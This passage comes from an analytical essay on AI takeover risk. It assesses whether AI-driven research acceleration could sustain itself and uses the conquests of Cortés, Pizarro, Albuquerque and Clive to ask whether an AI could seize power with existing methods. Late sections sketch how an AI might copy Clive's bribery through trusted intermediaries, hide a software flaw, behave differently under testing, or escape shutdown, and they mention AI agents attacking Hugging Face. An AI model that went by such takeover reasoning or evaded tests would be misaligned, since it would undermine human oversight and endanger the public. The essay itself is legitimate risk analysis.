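Cunningham and colleagues measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that an acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff estimated, the gain is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, and they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

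But 9% is an average over 16 points, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, above the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The pace of progress may not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with the growing difficulty of research, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. In its model, AI can improve quickly for other reasons while this feedback is weak, and the feedback can become self-sustaining before progress visibly speeds up.

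### How far known methods could go

Known methods will probably speed up AI research at least somewhat. AI already does much of the coding at Anthropic, and automated experiments can find improvements wherever there is a good metric to optimize. Public records show no large effect so far, but they can't show what happens inside AI companies.

A bounded acceleration fits the evidence better. Faster engineering would bring progress forward until the need for human judgment, limited chips or a shortage of easy improvements slowed it down. Anthropic considers a version where progress stalls until somebody finds a replacement for the Transformer, though it thinks this unlikely. In that case, the path reading would be right about runaway self-improvement, because the process would need a discovery to continue.

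A limited speedup could still be dangerous. Suppose a company spends three months testing each new model for dangerous abilities. If progress became five times as fast, the field would advance as much in those three months as it used to in fifteen. The company could automate some of the testing, but it couldn't learn in a week how a model behaves over a year of use. A few months of very fast progress could also give one company or government a large lead, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

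AI could speed up AI research in a self-sustaining way using only known methods, but nobody has shown that this is happening. AI would have to take over most of the judgment that people now supply, and either the supply of chips would have to keep growing or research would have to depend less on them. Judging results well is an ordinary skill of good researchers, so an AI could learn it without making a discovery.

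Even if the process did need a new concept, a human researcher could find it. AI companies employ thousands of people, some of whom are looking for a successor to the Transformer. If one of them finds it, AI systems that have never produced an original idea could help test, build and deploy it within weeks.

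## Conquests won with existing techniques

Nobody has seen an AI system try to take over a country, so the closest evidence comes from small groups of people who did. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests of the early sixteenth century to answer people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He argued that the conquerors had only modest advantages in weapons, diplomacy and experience, yet took regions with thousands of times as many people as they had.

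If he is right, the path reading is doubtful even for takeover, where it looked strongest. He based his essay on encyclopedia articles, as he said himself, so its claims need checking against historians' work.

### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage, and governed through him for several months. He also fought a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs rebelled and drove him out with heavy losses.

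Cortés came back with far more help. His army for the final campaign had 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native Americans, according to the economic historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). The army took Tenochtitlan in 1521 after a three-month siege.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 167 men and, at first, no native allies. The emperor, Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his brother, agreed to a meeting. Pizarro's men surprised Atahualpa's bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000, captured him, and extorted 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold before killing him in 1533. The Spaniards found allies on the way to Cuzco, the Inca capital, and took it the same year, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards and their native allies held Cuzco for a year against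 more than 100,000 men. The fighting continued until 1572.

In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing its main harbors rather than conquering empires. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 with the help of a local corsair, and Malacca in 1511 against nearly twenty times as many defenders. At Malacca, his soldiers used pikes to turn back war elephants. The fortress the Portuguese built there withstood a siege in 1568 by a force ten times as large as the garrison and its allies.

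Kokotajlo suggests that such a force could take a region 10,000 times its size, roughly the ratio of five million people to 500 men. But this ratio compares soldiers with a whole population, including farmers and children. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, and the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000. The two armies were fairly similar in size, and Europeans made up about 1% of the winning one. It is more surprising that the Europeans ended up ruling their native allies.

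### Smallpox

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Gillen) objected that disease had decided the conquests in the Americas. Europeans had lived with smallpox and measles for centuries, while Native Americans had no resistance to them. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle over the succession became the civil war. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and the invaders needed quinine to survive malaria. In *Born to die* (1998), the historian Noble David Cook also attributes the conquest of the Americas to disease rather than military force.

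Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no such help. He added that even if disease destroyed 90% of the Americans' strength, a few hundred men still had to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1.

Barnett didn't accept the arithmetic. He answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command and hardly counts as a civilization any more. He could imagine an Inca expedition capturing Madrid if 90% of the Spanish had died. One reader took him to mean that such a society loses at least 99.9% of its power, and a 99.9% loss would reduce the odds from 10,000:1 to 10:1. Barnett thought the lesson for AI was about engineered pandemics, and that Afonso's trading ports were too unlike whole civilizations to prove much.

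The timing of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico fits Barnett's argument poorly. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, after Cortés had ruled through the emperor and been thrown out. It killed the new Aztec king, which helped Cortés. But it also killed many of Cortés's allies, though he replaced their dead leaders with men loyal to him. The Aztecs still had enough warriors and organization to hold out for three months.

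The 90% figure is also misleading for the years of conquest, because it describes a decline over several generations. Kokotajlo recalled that about half the population had died by then. Hoffman cites research suggesting that the population would have recovered from the epidemics alone, and that the conquest prevented this through war, forced labor and the breakup of families. He also doubts that smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro, although some epidemic had.

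Kokotajlo later read a long nineteenth-century history of both conquests, after writing down what he expected to find. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. This range is wide, and a commenter objected that historians now have much better documents than the book's author had. Kokotajlo had added a warning to his essay that the lesson might hold only in periods of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading more history.

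Pizarro's conquest of Peru probably counts as one won with existing techniques, even if an epidemic helped cause the civil war that was ending when he arrived. It's hard to know whether his 167 men could have got near a secure emperor. But civil wars often happen without epidemics, so an attacker who needs a civil war may only have to wait for one.

### Allies or weapons

J. C. Sharman (2018), a professor of international relations at Cambridge, doubts that superior weapons explain much of this. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that the innovations that transformed war within Europe were missing from European expeditions overseas. Massed musketeers firing in volleys, for example, hardly ever fought outside Europe. He thinks Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to states they couldn't beat.

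His later book, *Empires of the Weak*, adds disease in the Americas, according to a review in the New York Journal of Books. It also argues that Europeans dominated the seas largely by default, because Asian and African rulers cared much more about land. This makes Afonso's success look smaller. The great land empires could tolerate losing a few harbors, although Malacca was a state in its own right and lost everything.

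Hoffman thinks the allies are evidence of what European weapons could do. Cortés's allies had not been able to take Tenochtitlan alone. They joined him because his men could break open the Aztec lines, letting the allies' much larger forces pour through. The city stood on an island in a lake, so Cortés had thirteen small armed galleys built some fifty miles away and carried there in pieces. The galleys defeated the Aztec canoes and cut off the city's food. Hoffman adds that every society has divisions, including the conquerors' own (other Spaniards murdered Pizarro), but that a small band of foreigners can exploit them only if it looks likely to win.

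There is little point in ranking the two causes for Mexico, since neither the 904 Europeans nor their 75,000 allies seem to have been able to win alone. Part of the wider disagreement is about definitions. Hoffman counts swords, training, supply and discipline as parts of "gunpowder technology", while Sharman treats organization and discipline as alternatives to superior weapons. Their disagreement over Asia is substantive, as Hoffman thinks Portuguese ships and forts frightened rulers there into making concessions. But neither historian credits the conquerors with discovering anything during the conquests.

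### Plassey

The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, gained control of Bengal in 1757 mainly by bargaining. Bengal's ruler, or nawab, Siraj-ud-Daulah, had about 50,000 men and 50 field guns at the battle of Plassey, according to the National Army Museum. The Past's *A victory of significance* puts Robert Clive's force at 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 Indian soldiers and eight cannon, while the World History Encyclopedia puts it at about 2,100 men. Clive was therefore outnumbered by between 17 and 24 to 1.

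Clive had already made a deal with part of the other side. A family of bankers, the Jagat Seths, feared that the nawab would seize their fortune. They and Clive secretly offered to put Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, on the throne. History Today's *The Battle of Plassey* describes how the conspirators promised enormous bribes to everyone involved and smuggled the agreement into the women's quarters of Mir Jafar's house because the nawab's spies were watching it. During the battle, Mir Jafar's troops mostly stood aside. He became nawab, but the Company held the real power.

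Barnett argued that Europeans took India only with vast fleets and a large technological lead. Kokotajlo cited Plassey in reply, and said that the fleets were a result of successful colonization. Plassey is in some ways a better example for him than Mexico, because the method was bribery, which everyone in Bengal's politics understood. The nawab suspected a plot but failed to stop it.

The bargain needed an army behind it to last. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 of the Company's men fought about 40,000 from an alliance that included the Mughal emperor. The Company's men won, but nearly 900 of them were killed, wounded or missing.

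An AI that wanted to copy Clive would need money, a discontented commander, and a way to convince him that it would keep its promises. The Company could point to its soldiers and its long record in trade. An AI might have to work through a person or firm the commander already trusted, which is closer to the modern coups that Davidson and his colleagues describe.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked only the successes. Three men from the same part of Europe had conquered three regions within a few decades, and he didn't think there had been many failures.

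The Portuguese had more failures than Kokotajlo suggests, and two were Afonso's. *Transactions of the Portuguese in India* describes how Afonso and Fernando Coutinho set out to attack the port of Calicut with thirty vessels and 1,800 soldiers. The defenders killed Coutinho, badly wounded Afonso, and drove the survivors back to their ships. In 1513 Afonso also failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. Kokotajlo describes the Portuguese plan as complete that year, but the failure at Aden left a large gap in it.

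Some Spanish expeditions failed too. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had gone to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto had horses, steel and experience from serving with Pizarro in Peru. He led some 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539, but he and about half of his men died, and the rest left without conquering anything. Hoffman notes that the Spanish and Portuguese also failed to conquer the Angolan kingdom of Ndongo.

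One success is enough to prove that a small force can sometimes take a large region, but these failures matter for how likely that is. If twenty expeditions set out and each has a one in ten chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and people will remember that one. Any single expedition would still probably fail. Spain and Portugal could keep trying after many failures, and the loss of Narváez in Florida didn't stop Pizarro from sailing to Peru. An AI whose developer shut it down after one failed attempt would be in a much worse position.

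De Soto's failure also suggests why the Aztecs and Incas fell. Both empires already had tax systems and officials who obeyed one man, so whoever controlled him could give the orders. In the 1570s, only about 150,000 people of Spanish descent lived among 8 to 10 million Native Americans in Spanish America. Hoffman says Europeans had a much harder time with less hierarchical peoples, such as those of the Great Plains, who adopted parts of European technology and kept fighting into the nineteenth century.

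Modern states are highly organized, as the Inca empire was, but most have rules for replacing a leader who dies or disappears. Someone who kidnapped an American president would not gain command of the army, because the vice president would take over.

### New to the target, new to the world

Very little of what the conquerors used was a discovery in the sense of premise 2, though much of it was completely new to the people they attacked.

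| Method | New to the world? | New to the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Horses, steel weapons and armor in Mexico and Peru | No | Yes |
| Armed galleys on the lake at Tenochtitlan | No | Yes |
| Seizing the emperor at a meeting in Peru | No, Cortés had also taken an emperor hostage | Apparently |
| Portuguese ships, cannon and pikes in the Indian Ocean | Mostly not | Partly |
| Buying an enemy commander at Plassey | No | No |

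Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* points out that European ship designs drew on Chinese and Islamic ones, and that iron, gunpowder and horses at first had no parallel in the Americas. Gunpowder had come from China. If a Roman army from fifteen centuries earlier could have crossed the ocean, it would probably have had many of Cortés's advantages over the Aztecs.

Conquerors whose methods were more familiar to their enemies took less territory or needed more help from inside. Cortés and Pizarro surprised whole empires and took them. Afonso, some of whose enemies had more cannon than he did, took ports. Clive's enemies already knew his methods, and he needed the help of their own general. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if surprise contributed much to the conquests.

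Kokotajlo's later reading supports this. He ranked horses first among the Spanish technologies, followed by steel armor and steel weapons, with guns some way behind, and thought the galleys might rank even higher. The Aztecs did not appreciate cannon or armed boats until they saw them in action. They learned quickly, but by losing battles, and they never quite mastered using pikes against cavalry. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. The Incas let Pizarro through their defenses, came unarmed to the meeting, and kept obeying their emperor after Pizarro captured him.

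Kokotajlo concedes that the Aztecs would probably have crushed Cortés, and much larger invasions after him, if they could have spent twenty years secretly watching the Spanish in Europe and the Caribbean. This implies that the Spanish advantage depended heavily on the Aztecs not knowing things they could have learned by reading or spying.

Kokotajlo offers Japan as a contrast. The Dutch warned the Japanese government before an American fleet arrived in 1853, and Japan's leader stayed well away from the Americans. Japan had to accept unequal trade terms, and the shogun's government fell fifteen years after the fleet arrived, but foreigners did not take over the country. Kokotajlo admits that Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more than the warning.

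The history of conquest also gives skeptics some support. By the estimates Hoffman uses, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, including Europe itself, and 84% in 1914. Between those dates, they gained steam-powered gunboats, repeating rifles and wider use of quinine. So existing techniques were enough to take empires, but Europeans came close to ruling the whole world only after a century of invention. This is the best evidence for the path reading in this history, and it concerns control of the whole world, not of a single state.

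These conquests are also consistent with the view that novel discovery is a sign of dangerous capability, because the conquerors had the general human ability to solve new problems. Cortés, for example, was very good at handling unfamiliar obstacles. After he was driven out of Tenochtitlan, he had a fleet built in the hills of Tlaxcala and returned to attack the city.

### Opponents who have read the same books

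An AI that planned a takeover from history books would be using methods its opponents could look up, and they could ask another copy of the same model what it would do in the AI's position. Developers can also run a model through thousands of tests before they release it. The Aztecs had no books about cavalry and no chance to practice against Cortés in a controlled setting before they fought him.

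The analogy is also weak on experience. Kokotajlo attributed the conquerors' skill at diplomacy mainly to practice, since the Spanish and Portuguese had been seizing islands and ports for decades. He recognized that no AI would have practiced taking over the world, but suggested that greater intelligence might make up for that. These conquests can't show whether it would, because by his own account the conquerors weren't much cleverer than the people they defeated.

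Still, people can be surprised by an attack even when they have access to the same knowledge as the attacker, as Hugging Face was when hundreds of AI agents attacked it with mostly familiar methods. An AI could also find a software flaw and keep it secret, so its opponents would not have the same knowledge.

An AI may also have more information about people than they have about it. Its training data includes many accounts of how people negotiate, what frightens them and why they change sides, while researchers can still explain only part of what happens inside a large model. Tests help make up for this, provided the model behaves the same way in them as it would outside.

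How long such an advantage lasts depends on whether people learn from the first cases. Small incidents could give them the warning that Kokotajlo thinks would have saved the Aztecs, but only if the companies involved report them and others pay attention. The Incas never heard about the fall of Tenochtitlan, even though it happened eleven years before Pizarro arrived in Peru.
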